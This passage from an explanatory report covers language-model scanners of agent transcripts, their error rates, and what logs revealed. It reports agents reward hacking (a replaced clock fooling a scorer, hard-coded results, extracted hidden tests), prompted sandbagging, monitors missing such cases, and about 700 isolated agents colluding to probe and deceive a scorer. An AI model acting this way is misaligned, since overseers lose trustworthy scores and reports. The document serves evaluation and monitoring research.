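The scanner also has to receive the right material. By default, Scout removes system messages, which often contain an agent's standing instructions. This does little harm when checking whether the agent refused, but a scanner checking whether it broke a rule may not receive the rule. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a judge looking for cheating needs the full set of instructions. Dubois and colleagues recommend splitting long transcripts because language models tend to overlook items in the middle of a long text, although splitting makes it harder to spot an inconsistency between distant parts.

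### Searching and clustering with Docent

Docent, Transluce's tool for the same work, is also useful to an evaluator who doesn't yet know what to look for. The evaluator describes a question to a coding agent, which writes a sequence of steps to answer it. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes two kinds of step. A query step selects or counts records and gives the same result every time. A reading step sends material to a language model, with one call for each row a query returned.

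In one example, a query selects 100 transcripts. A model then summarises the agent's mistakes in a sentence or two, with a separate call for each transcript. Another query gathers the summaries into a single row, and a final call sorts them into five to ten groups. The evaluator can then search every transcript for the most interesting kind of mistake.

Docent shows citations as clickable links, but Transluce's *Docent Agent* warns that each step can cite only what it received. In its example, the final call received summaries, so its citations link to those summaries, and the evaluator has to trace back through the plan to reach the transcripts. If a summary omits a mistake, the groups made from the summaries will omit it too.

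Transluce also warns against testing a hypothesis by asking a model to compare two transcripts, because the model is likely to report a difference even if no valid one exists. Transluce recommends having the model measure each transcript separately, for example by how long the agent explored files before starting work, and then comparing the numbers.

Docent's earlier workflow centred on rubrics, written descriptions of the behaviour to look for. A judge model marked each run "match" or "no match". Transluce's *Search and Clustering* no longer recommends this as the main workflow, but reading steps also need precise descriptions. Transluce points out that behaviours such as cheating are easy to recognise but hard to define, and judges interpret a rubric literally.

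### What is a flag worth?

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 transcripts and 2 percent of them contain the behaviour. The scanner finds 90 percent of the true cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Behaviour absent | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged transcripts, or 27 percent, are true cases. The scanner is fairly accurate, but the behaviour is rare, so even a small error rate on the 980 transcripts without it produces 49 false flags, more than the 18 correct flags from the 20 transcripts with it. An evaluator who reported the raw flags would put the behaviour at 6.7 percent, more than three times the true rate of 2 percent.

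The choice of validation set can hide this problem. Scout compares a scanner's answers with a file of human labels and displays the percentage that match, according to Meridian Labs' *Validation*. The scanner in the table would match on 949 of the 1,000 transcripts, but a scanner that never flagged anything would match on 980. To keep such a scanner from scoring well, evaluators usually include extra positive cases, and Kirgis and colleagues recommend a balanced set. On a set with 500 positives and 500 negatives, however, the scanner in the table would flag 450 true cases and 25 false ones, for a precision of 95 percent, compared with 27 percent (18 of 67 flags) on the original 1,000 transcripts.

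If the evaluator knows both error rates, the true frequency can be recovered from the raw count. Let p be the true frequency, s the share of true cases that the scanner flags, and f the share of other transcripts that it flags. The flagged share q is then

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f,

which rearranges to

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, the correct 2 percent. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

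The correction works only if the error rates are accurate. If the evaluator put the false positive rate, f, at 4 percent, the estimate would rise to 3.1 percent, and at 6 percent it would fall to 0.8 percent. The evaluator would need about 1,800 human-checked negatives to know f to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence, which is more than the whole collection contains.

With so few flags, it is easier to read all 67. The evaluator would find the 18 true cases and divide by the recall of 0.9 to get 20. This method doesn't require knowing f, but it does require knowing the recall, which is hard to measure for a rare behaviour. The 933 unflagged transcripts contain only two missed cases, and a random sample of 100 has an 80 percent chance of containing neither. To measure recall, an evaluator needs known positives from another source.

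### METR's labelled transcripts

METR uses scanners in its assessments of new models. It runs Scout through Hawk, its system for evaluations on a computing cluster. The sample configuration in METR's *Running Scout Scans* uses GPT-5 to look for reward hacking, sandbagging and broken test environments. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a task or its scoring in a way the designers did not intend, and sandbagging means deliberately underperforming. Hawk can also limit a scan to runs above a given score, where reward hacking would distort the results most.

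In 2025, METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) because it had no reliable set of known cases to test its scanners on. The dataset contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. To find natural cases, METR searched its existing runs for anomalous scores and for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and used some automated classification. People then reviewed each positive case. The search found 103 examples of reward hacking, 32 of agents giving up with ample resources left, and smaller numbers of other behaviours, but no severe examples of sandbagging.

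METR therefore created sandbagging cases by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse certain kinds of work or imitate a weaker model, without mentioning this in its code or replies. This added 1,505 runs. The model's reasoning often revealed the instruction with phrases like "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task", so METR had another model change them to "I want to sabotage this task". METR applied the same procedure to the reasoning in all runs so that signs of editing would not distinguish the prompted ones.

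The rest of the dataset is for comparison. Reviewers confirmed that 1,014 runs were benign, and METR presumes another 8,229 are, with an estimated labelling error of 6 percent. METR tested its scanners, which it calls monitors, only on transcripts that people had reviewed. Each monitor received a transcript in pieces, with the first five messages repeated for context, and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10 with a reason.

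| Behaviour | AUROC of the best monitor | True cases caught at a 5% false-positive rate | Effect of hiding the reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.96 | 87% | Little difference |
| Sandbagging | 0.91 | 78% | Worse detection |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. METR chose a false-positive rate of 5 percent because its staff can review roughly that many false alarms during an evaluation. Unlike precision, these figures don't depend on how common the behaviour is.

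Reasoning text helps monitors detect sandbagging because the other evidence can be thin. An agent that underperforms on purpose can submit a plausible wrong answer, whereas an agent that cheats on a coding task has to put the cheat in its code, where a monitor can find it. The size of the effect is less clear, since METR writes that hiding the reasoning "meaningfully harms" detection of sandbagging but later calls the loss a slight dip. METR found no difference for reward hacking, but this is weak evidence because it had few reward-hacking runs with visible reasoning.

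METR also had a model rewrite the reasoning to make it shorter, vaguer, multilingual or full of digressions, and the monitors did about as well as before. But METR told the model to preserve the content and, when making the reasoning vaguer, to keep any mention of sabotage. The test therefore shows that monitors can cope with a strange style, but not that they would catch an agent that left its intention out of its reasoning.

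Some of the monitors' errors were basic. In one run, an agent that had to make a program faster replaced the clock so that the scoring script would measure a thousandth of the real time, and added a comment about shrinking "the notion of time seen by the scorer". A monitor based on o4-mini, an OpenAI model, gave the run a score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers. An evaluator who relied on that explanation would have been more confident in the wrong score.

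The real error rates are probably higher than those in the table. METR compared reward hacking and sandbagging with entirely benign runs, and the monitors' performance fell when it added runs with other kinds of bad behaviour. Many of the prompted cases are also obvious. However, METR used one untuned prompt for all its monitors, so a better prompt might catch more.

### Newer tests of language-model judges

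Kirgis and colleagues tested newer judges on a harder question. They asked whether each of the 50 tasks in a customer-service benchmark was faulty, for instance because the answer key contradicted the company policy that the agent had to follow. Their manual review found 25 faulty tasks, and they compared this result with the verdicts of two language models and of a separate team at Amazon.

| Reviewer | Faulty tasks found, of 25 | Sound tasks wrongly flagged, of 25 | Precision |
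|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23 | 12 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| Amazon's team | 20 | 4 | 83% |

The models missed fewer faulty tasks than the Amazon team but raised many more false alarms. The false alarms are acceptable if a person checks every flag, as Kirgis and colleagues did. Without that check, the results would be poor, especially for rare behaviours. A scanner with GPT-5's error rates would flag about 490 of the 1,000 transcripts in the earlier example, only 18 of them correctly. The recall figures may also be too high, because Kirgis and colleagues began their manual review after the judges had produced their first flags.

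Adding a second model doesn't eliminate false alarms. Both models flagged the same 29 tasks, but only 25 were faulty, so at least four of the shared flags were wrong.

In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a model on applying general labels such as "planning" and "reasoning". They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On ten broad categories, two people reached 0.87 with each other, and the model reached 0.74 with one of them. On 46 finer categories, the figures were 0.72 and 0.71. The sample was only 20 sentences. These came from research papers about agents, which made the test easier than labelling raw transcripts.

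### Does a judge only move the problem up a level?

Evaluators turn to logs because they do not trust scores alone. If a language model reads the logs for them, they have to trust that model, and evaluating it may require another judge. Kirgis and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal. They also object that running the strongest models over transcripts of a million tokens is expensive, and that the money might be better spent on more tests.

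They reply that log analysis does not have to be perfect to be worth doing. Looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent judge. Judging also takes less compute, because the judge reads the transcript a few times, while an agent processes its growing history at every step.

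The point about cost is convincing, but whether judging is easier than acting depends on the question. Judging is clearly easier for refusals, where the reader only has to recognise what the agent did. To decide whether an answer key contradicts a policy, the judge has to work through much of the task itself, and in that test the models wrongly flagged between a third and a half of the sound tasks. The altered clock shows that even a simple reading task can go wrong.

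An evaluator can check a judge without a second judge if people have labelled enough transcripts to measure the first one's errors. Those measurements apply only to the setup that was tested, and Dubois and colleagues advise validating a scanner again whenever its model changes. They also note that judges sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models, so an evaluator should measure errors separately for each model under test.

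Human labels also have limits. The two human teams in the customer-service test disagreed on 9 of the 50 tasks. When careful people disagree this often, a judge's measured accuracy depends partly on whose labels the evaluator uses. Sandbagging is even harder to label. METR expects that a sophisticated case could look just like a weaker model's work and might be impossible to detect from the transcript. In such a case, a human reviewer would see the same text as the judge and could not supply the correct label.

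## What have logs revealed that scores concealed?

Even with imperfect scanners, evaluators who read transcripts have found many misleading scores. A benchmark usually reports only the share of tasks an agent completed. A company that deploys an agent based on this score assumes that it reflects the agent's real ability, that the ability will carry over to the company's own work, and that the agent does no harm while reaching a correct result. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of published agent logs, compared their findings with reports from METR, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, and grouped the problems by which of these assumptions they undermine.

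### Threats to what a score means

Some scores misstate capability, which Kirgis and colleagues call a threat to internal validity. CAISI found that agents taking the Cybench hacking test had come across online solutions containing the exact flags, so their scores overstated their hacking skill. By contrast, CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17 percent.

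An accurate score may still lack external validity, meaning that it is a poor guide to real use. METR found that project maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real code. Many objections concerned readability, code quality and the project's standards. Reviewers can see these faults in the finished code, so this case supports reading an agent's output more than reading every step it took.

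Limits on an agent's token budget can have a similar effect. In one analysis of cybersecurity tests, agents kept improving as they used more tokens, up to 50 million, so a test with a lower limit would underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could also count as a threat to internal validity if the test claims to measure general hacking ability.

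Agents can also do harm on the way to a correct result. In a study of web agents that managed code repositories and online shops under a written safety policy, nearly 40 percent of the successful tasks involved violations of that policy. Failures vary in harm too, but a coding agent that makes a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that deletes a whole branch of a project. In another case, OpenAI's o3 considered in its chain of thought whether to underperform on a test of its abilities, then answered honestly. Its score would have been the same if it had never considered underperforming.

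### Faulty tasks in tau-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues tested their judges on tau-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark from the company Sierra. In each of its 50 tasks, a language model plays a customer with a request. The agent has to talk to the customer, look up and change records in a database, and follow the airline's written policy. The study covered 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all with the same simple scaffold.

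The study reports scores as pass^5, the probability that an agent would succeed at a task five times out of five. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^5 = C(c, 5) / C(n, 5),

where C(a, 5) is the number of ways to choose five runs out of a. The overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeded in eight runs out of ten would get 56/252, or 22 percent, for that task, so the measure heavily penalises occasional mistakes.

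To find faulty tasks, Kirgis and colleagues first looked for those with success rates below 5 percent across all agents and relatively more failures among the more capable agents. The second sign is useful because stronger agents should do better on a task that is merely difficult. The researchers used these cases to write a rubric, which two judge models applied to failed runs. The judges checked whether the agent had followed the policy, whether it had reasonably done what the customer asked, and whether a benchmark error best explained the failure. The researchers confirmed 25 faulty tasks by hand and sorted them into three groups.

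| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| The customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The simulated customer confuses the direction of a flight |
| The database, a tool or the grading is wrong | 8 | The tool for cabin upgrades changes only the price |

When they excluded these tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. They conclude that the original benchmark understated the agents' capability by about half.

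The rise in average pass^5 from 20.8 to 40.0 percent is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it looks, because of how the search began. The 25 excluded tasks were half of the total, so their average pass^5 must have been 2 × 20.8 − 40.0, or 1.6 percent. Removing tasks that agents almost never passed reliably would nearly double the average even if nothing were wrong with those tasks.

The better evidence that the tasks are faulty comes from the manual review and the separate check by Amazon's team. Kirgis and colleagues learned of Amazon's work only after finishing their own, and 20 tasks appear on both lists, whereas two random lists of the same lengths would share about 12. The benchmark clearly has many faulty tasks, but only rerunning the agents on corrected versions would show how well they would do. The average would be about 40 percent if the corrected tasks proved as easy as the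 other 25, and would stay near 21 percent if they proved as hard as before.

The rubric also covers only errors that lower scores. Under it, the judge must stop once it finds that a run passed, so it cannot find an answer key that accepts a wrong action. Such faults would inflate scores, and some may remain among the 25 tasks that the researchers kept.

A second analysis of the kept tasks tested whether a good score means that an agent can cope with customers who argue. In 13 of the 25 tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to press for something the policy forbids. A judge model counted how often the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Persuasion resistance is 1 minus that rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

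With only 13 tasks, a few conversations can change the result a lot. The judge also attributes a violation to persuasion whenever the violation comes after pressure from the customer and gives the customer what they wanted. Some agents might have granted the same request without pressure. An evaluator could check by running the tasks with a customer who asks only once. The airline would lose the money either way, but pass^5 does not distinguish an improper refund from a harmless failure.

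### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found similar problems across several benchmarks. It tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, using 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. It then used Docent to examine 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks: AssistantBench (web research tasks), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench.

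Some agents had taken shortcuts. In eight AssistantBench cases, an agent found the benchmark's answers, either in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, several agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Kapoor and colleagues checked only flagged transcripts by hand, so the true number of AssistantBench cases may be higher than eight.

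Other transcripts showed agents making costly mistakes, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. Web benchmarks score such a run zero, the same as a run in which the agent declines to answer.

The transcripts also showed that the test setup hindered the agents. In roughly 40 percent of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser, a missing file or an unavailable code library. AssistantBench's instructions called for a blank answer if agents could not find the information, while the scaffold's instructions called for an answer marked as unsuccessful. Some models explained why they were abstaining, and the scorer counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

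Kapoor and colleagues also had to discard some of their own results. They had tested a scaffold from tau-Bench's official repository that gives the agent a few worked examples. After paying for the runs, they found in the transcripts that these examples included actual benchmark tasks, so the agent had seen some of the test material in advance. On this benchmark, leaked examples could raise an agent's score and faulty tasks could lower it, and neither effect would be visible in the final percentage.

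The numbers are less helpful for explaining why agents succeed. Runs in which an agent corrected its own error were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, and agents that checked their results were 13 to 87 percent more likely to. But a stronger model may both check more and solve more tasks, and some tasks are easier to check than others. To measure how much checking contributes, an evaluator would have to run the same model on the same tasks with and without checking.

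### One model, three time horizons

Finding the shortcuts does not always produce a better score. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

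GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how it scored these runs.

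| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Transformer notes that the lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

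Each treatment has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, but nobody can check this from the log if the model never seriously tried. Counting it as success gives the same credit for stealing the answer as for writing the program. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. All three estimates also depend on detection, because any cheating that METR missed counts as an honest success.

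Kirgis and colleagues argue that how an agent succeeds matters, because a benchmark is meant to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that relies on a flaw in the test may disappear when the environment changes. This is convincing if the agent will be used for ordinary programming, where there is no hidden answer to extract. But someone studying whether agents can get around restrictions has good reason to treat the same exploit as evidence of capability.

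METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer, to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions, but it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

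The high cheating rate may also not be a fixed trait of the model, because METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect it. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggests OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If a future model's logs looked much cleaner, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

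### Motives in the Hugging Face records

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used logs to investigate why the agents in the Hugging Face incident acted as they did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and submit a flag as proof. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then took part in the attack.

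Wijk and colleagues established from the messages that the agents had soon worked out how to generate valid flags without solving the tasks. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so instead of simply submitting them, they began working together to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts for this, so an agent that submitted a forged flag would have passed, and its score would have looked like any other success.

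To study motives, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several labels.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
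| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program the agent had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labelling model also assigned each agent a main motive. This was understanding the scorer for around 60 percent of agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30 percent. At least 86 of the 100 agents had both labels, so the choice of main motive was often a matter of interpretation. Wijk and colleagues consider the two motives hard to separate, because an agent could look for earlier records to learn about the scorer.

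In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the reason the agents most often gave for the attack in their chains of thought was to learn how the scorer works. The full report goes beyond what the agents wrote, concluding that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding the scorer.

The records are good evidence of what the agents wrote. Wijk and colleagues traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the agent responsible, and 93 to the exact step. They estimate that the transcripts cover just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool results the agents had falsified, but every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. A search for agents that altered their chains of thought to fool the scorer found none. The falsified results therefore cast more doubt on the record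 of what some agents did than on the reasons they wrote down.

The labels are less reliable. The investigators did not have time to check them closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol made serious mistakes elsewhere in the analysis, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make the agents' motives look more innocent than they were. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have caught any. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the labelling, because OpenAI allowed the report to quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning and the rest are paraphrased.

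The agents' behaviour gives the explanation some independent support. They had been trying to learn about the scorer for days before the attack, and some sacrificed their own tasks to do so. Many were confident their tasks were impossible, which would have given them less reason to look for solutions.

But even if the labels are accurate and the agents wrote down their reasoning honestly, that would not prove that this motive caused them to join. It is also disputed whether models write down their real motives. Wijk and colleagues report that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent soon joined in. One researcher pointed out that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents. Agents trained this way might have followed the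 group whatever the goal was, and then written about the scorer because everyone else was discussing it.

An experiment in a sealed simulation could help separate these explanations. The investigators could give new agents the same messages, truthfully tell some of them that the scorer checks only the flag, and compare how many in each group try to join. If the agents wanted to learn about the scorer, those who were told should be less likely to join. Wijk and colleagues could not run this experiment on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

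## Can changing the prompt show why a model answered as it did?

The simulation that might explain the Hugging Face agents' behaviour would be a controlled experiment on the prompt. Evaluators can run such experiments on any model they can still prompt, without access to its activations.

For example, a model might choose B on a multiple-choice question after the user writes, "My professor thinks the answer is B." To find out whether that sentence affected the answer, the evaluator runs the question many times with it and many times without it, keeps everything else the same, and compares how often the model chooses B. One reply to each version is not enough, because the same prompt can produce different answers.

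Deleting the sentence also makes the prompt shorter and less personal. To control for this, the evaluator can add a third version with a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "My professor has an office on campus." Alternating the versions helps keep a change in the provider's model partway through from affecting one version more than the others. The scoring has to cover every way the behaviour can appear. If a new prompt turns open refusals into evasive answers, a scanner that counts only open refusals will wrongly show that the model refuses less.

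### How many runs does a comparison need?

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true probabilities of B under the two prompts. A common approximation for the number of runs needed with each prompt is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 applies to a test that detects a real difference of this size 80 percent of the time and reports a difference 5 percent of the time when none exists.

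| First prompt | Second prompt | Runs with each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | about 90 |
| 50% | 40% | about 385 |
| 50% | 45% | about 1,560 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. If the interface returns log-probabilities and the model answers immediately with a single letter, one call per prompt can replace these runs. If the model reasons first, the letter's probability depends on the reasoning in that run, so the evaluator still has to sample multiple runs.

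These figures are for a single question, so the evaluator needs many questions to show that professors' opinions sway the model in general. Trying many different changes also raises the risk of a false alarm. With 12 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 percent if none of the changes has any effect. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests.

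### Dividing the credit between two hints

Often the evaluator has a prompt with dozens of sentences and doesn't know which ones influenced the reply. Attribution methods score each part of the prompt by its influence. Without gradients, the evaluator has to compute these scores by removing parts of the prompt and measuring what changes.

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes each part of the prompt in turn and records how far the probability of the answer falls. It needs one altered prompt for each part. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls it takes to approximate all these values at once, given an assumption about the model's stability.

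The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Here the players are the n parts of the prompt, which form the set N. Let f(S) be the probability of the answer when the prompt contains only the parts in S. The Shapley value of part i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

with the sum running over every set S of parts that leaves out i. This is the average amount that part i adds, over all the orders in which someone could add the parts one by one.

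Leave-one-out and the Shapley value can give very different scores. Suppose the prompt contains the professor's opinion and a line from an answer key, both pointing to B. The model chooses B with probability 0.2 with neither hint, 0.9 with either one alone, and 0.9 with both. Leave-one-out gives each hint a score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the hints can be added. A hint adds 0.7 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0 = 0.35.

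Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting this hint while keeping the other, which is zero. The Shapley value measures the hint's share of the total rise of 0.7, averaged over the orders in which the hints could be added. An evaluator who looked only at leave-one-out might conclude that the hints had no influence, while one who looked only at the Shapley values might expect deleting one hint to make B less likely.

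The Shapley value also can't show how the hints combine:

| How the hints work | Neither | One alone | Both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Their effects add up | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| The model needs both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

With two hints, it is better to report all four probabilities than any score derived from them. Testing every subset soon becomes impractical, because n parts require 2ⁿ prompts, which is 1,024 for ten parts and more than a million for twenty. The exact calculation is best suited to prompts with a few clearly separate parts. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Shapley values on prompts of this kind, with information about several components of a consumer price index as separate experimental treatments.

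### Fitting a simple formula

For longer prompts, an evaluator can fit a simple formula to the model's behaviour. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this for prompts that contain documents. The method deletes each sentence with probability one half, calculates how likely the original reply is given what remains, and repeats this with new random deletions. It then fits a linear formula in which each sentence's weight is its score. Because a statement in the reply usually depends on only a few sentences, the fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, which reduces the number of altered prompts needed. In one example, 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

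ContextCite gives all altered inputs equal weight, while LIME, a similar method in Google's Learning Interpretability Tool, gives more weight to those close to the original.

A linear formula can't represent redundant hints. When fitted directly to the four probabilities in the example, it gives each hint a weight of 0.35 and predicts a probability of 0.375 with neither hint and an impossible 1.075 with both. ContextCite prevents impossible values by fitting the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Without the pressure towards zero, that version would predict 0.38 with neither hint, 0.79 with one and 0.96 with both, when the true values are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of failure when many sources contain the same information. They suggest leaving a few altered prompts out of the fit and using them to check the formula's predictions.

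### How well do these methods work on language models?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on replies from two open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks. They deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the original statement fell. With 32 altered prompts, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. In another test, they planted instructions in a document to hijack the model's reply, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 percent of the time. This is a favourable case because the planted passage has a large effect that no other passage duplicates.

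Many outside evaluators can't run ContextCite. It needs the probability of an existing reply under an altered prompt, and chat interfaces that return log-probabilities usually do so only for tokens the model has just generated. Its successor, described in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), uses attention weights, which these interfaces don't return either.

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) presents a method that needs only text. It deletes words from the prompt, generates a new reply, and measures how many words the new reply shares with the original, giving more weight to rare words. A word's score is the average similarity for prompts that include it minus the average for prompts that don't. This score omits the weights in the Shapley formula, so it generally isn't the Shapley value when the prompt has more than two words.

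To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether they scored lower than the original words. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when a language model rated the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should produce almost no gap, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap could come from chance or from the set-up. Shared words are also a poor measure of meaning, since "Approve the loan" and "Do not approve the loan" count as similar although the decisions are opposite.

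The theory behind the Shapley value also assumes that the same input always gives the same output. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that sampled replies violate this assumption, so the value's useful properties are no longer guaranteed. An evaluator can avoid this problem by estimating the probability of a fixed answer from many runs, but running all 1,024 combinations of ten prompt parts 100 times each would take 102,400 calls. Open-ended replies may have no fixed answer to count, and *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) finds no well-founded theory of Shapley values for that case.

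Some methods make fewer calls to the closed model by using a second model. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) keeps the closed model's reply fixed and uses a smaller open model to calculate how likely that reply is under each changed prompt. On two benchmarks, it reports more informative scores than leave-one-out with far fewer calls to the closed model. But the scores describe how the smaller model responds to the changes, and the closed model may respond differently. *AttriBoT* (2024), which speeds up leave-one-out partly by substituting a smaller model for the target model, finds that smaller substitutes reproduce the target model's attributions less faithfully.

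Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train the stand-in on the closed model's replies. One network learns to distinguish real pairs of prompts and replies from mismatched ones. It then guides the training of a second network, which picks out the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen sentence of the reply. Once trained, the second network runs without further calls to the closed model. The researchers describe their method as observational rather than causal. A prompt sentence may fit the reply because both are about the same subject, even if the closed model would have written the same reply without that sentence.

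### When the model already knows the answer

Attribution scores are also hard to interpret when the model learned the same information in training. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested four methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, on open models. They ranked the passages in a prompt by score, fine-tuned the model on the relevant information, and ranked the passages again. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

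Trinh and colleagues also built a set of 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Each came with three passages from texts used to fine-tune the model and three from texts left out. They adapted the four methods to guess which passages came from the fine-tuning texts, and concluded that the scores could not distinguish those passages from the others.

Knowledge in the weights works like a redundant hint that the evaluator can't delete. If the model chooses B with probability 0.9 whichever hints the prompt includes, leave-one-out and the Shapley value both give the professor's opinion a score of 0. A score near zero can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant or that it supports an answer the model would have given anyway.

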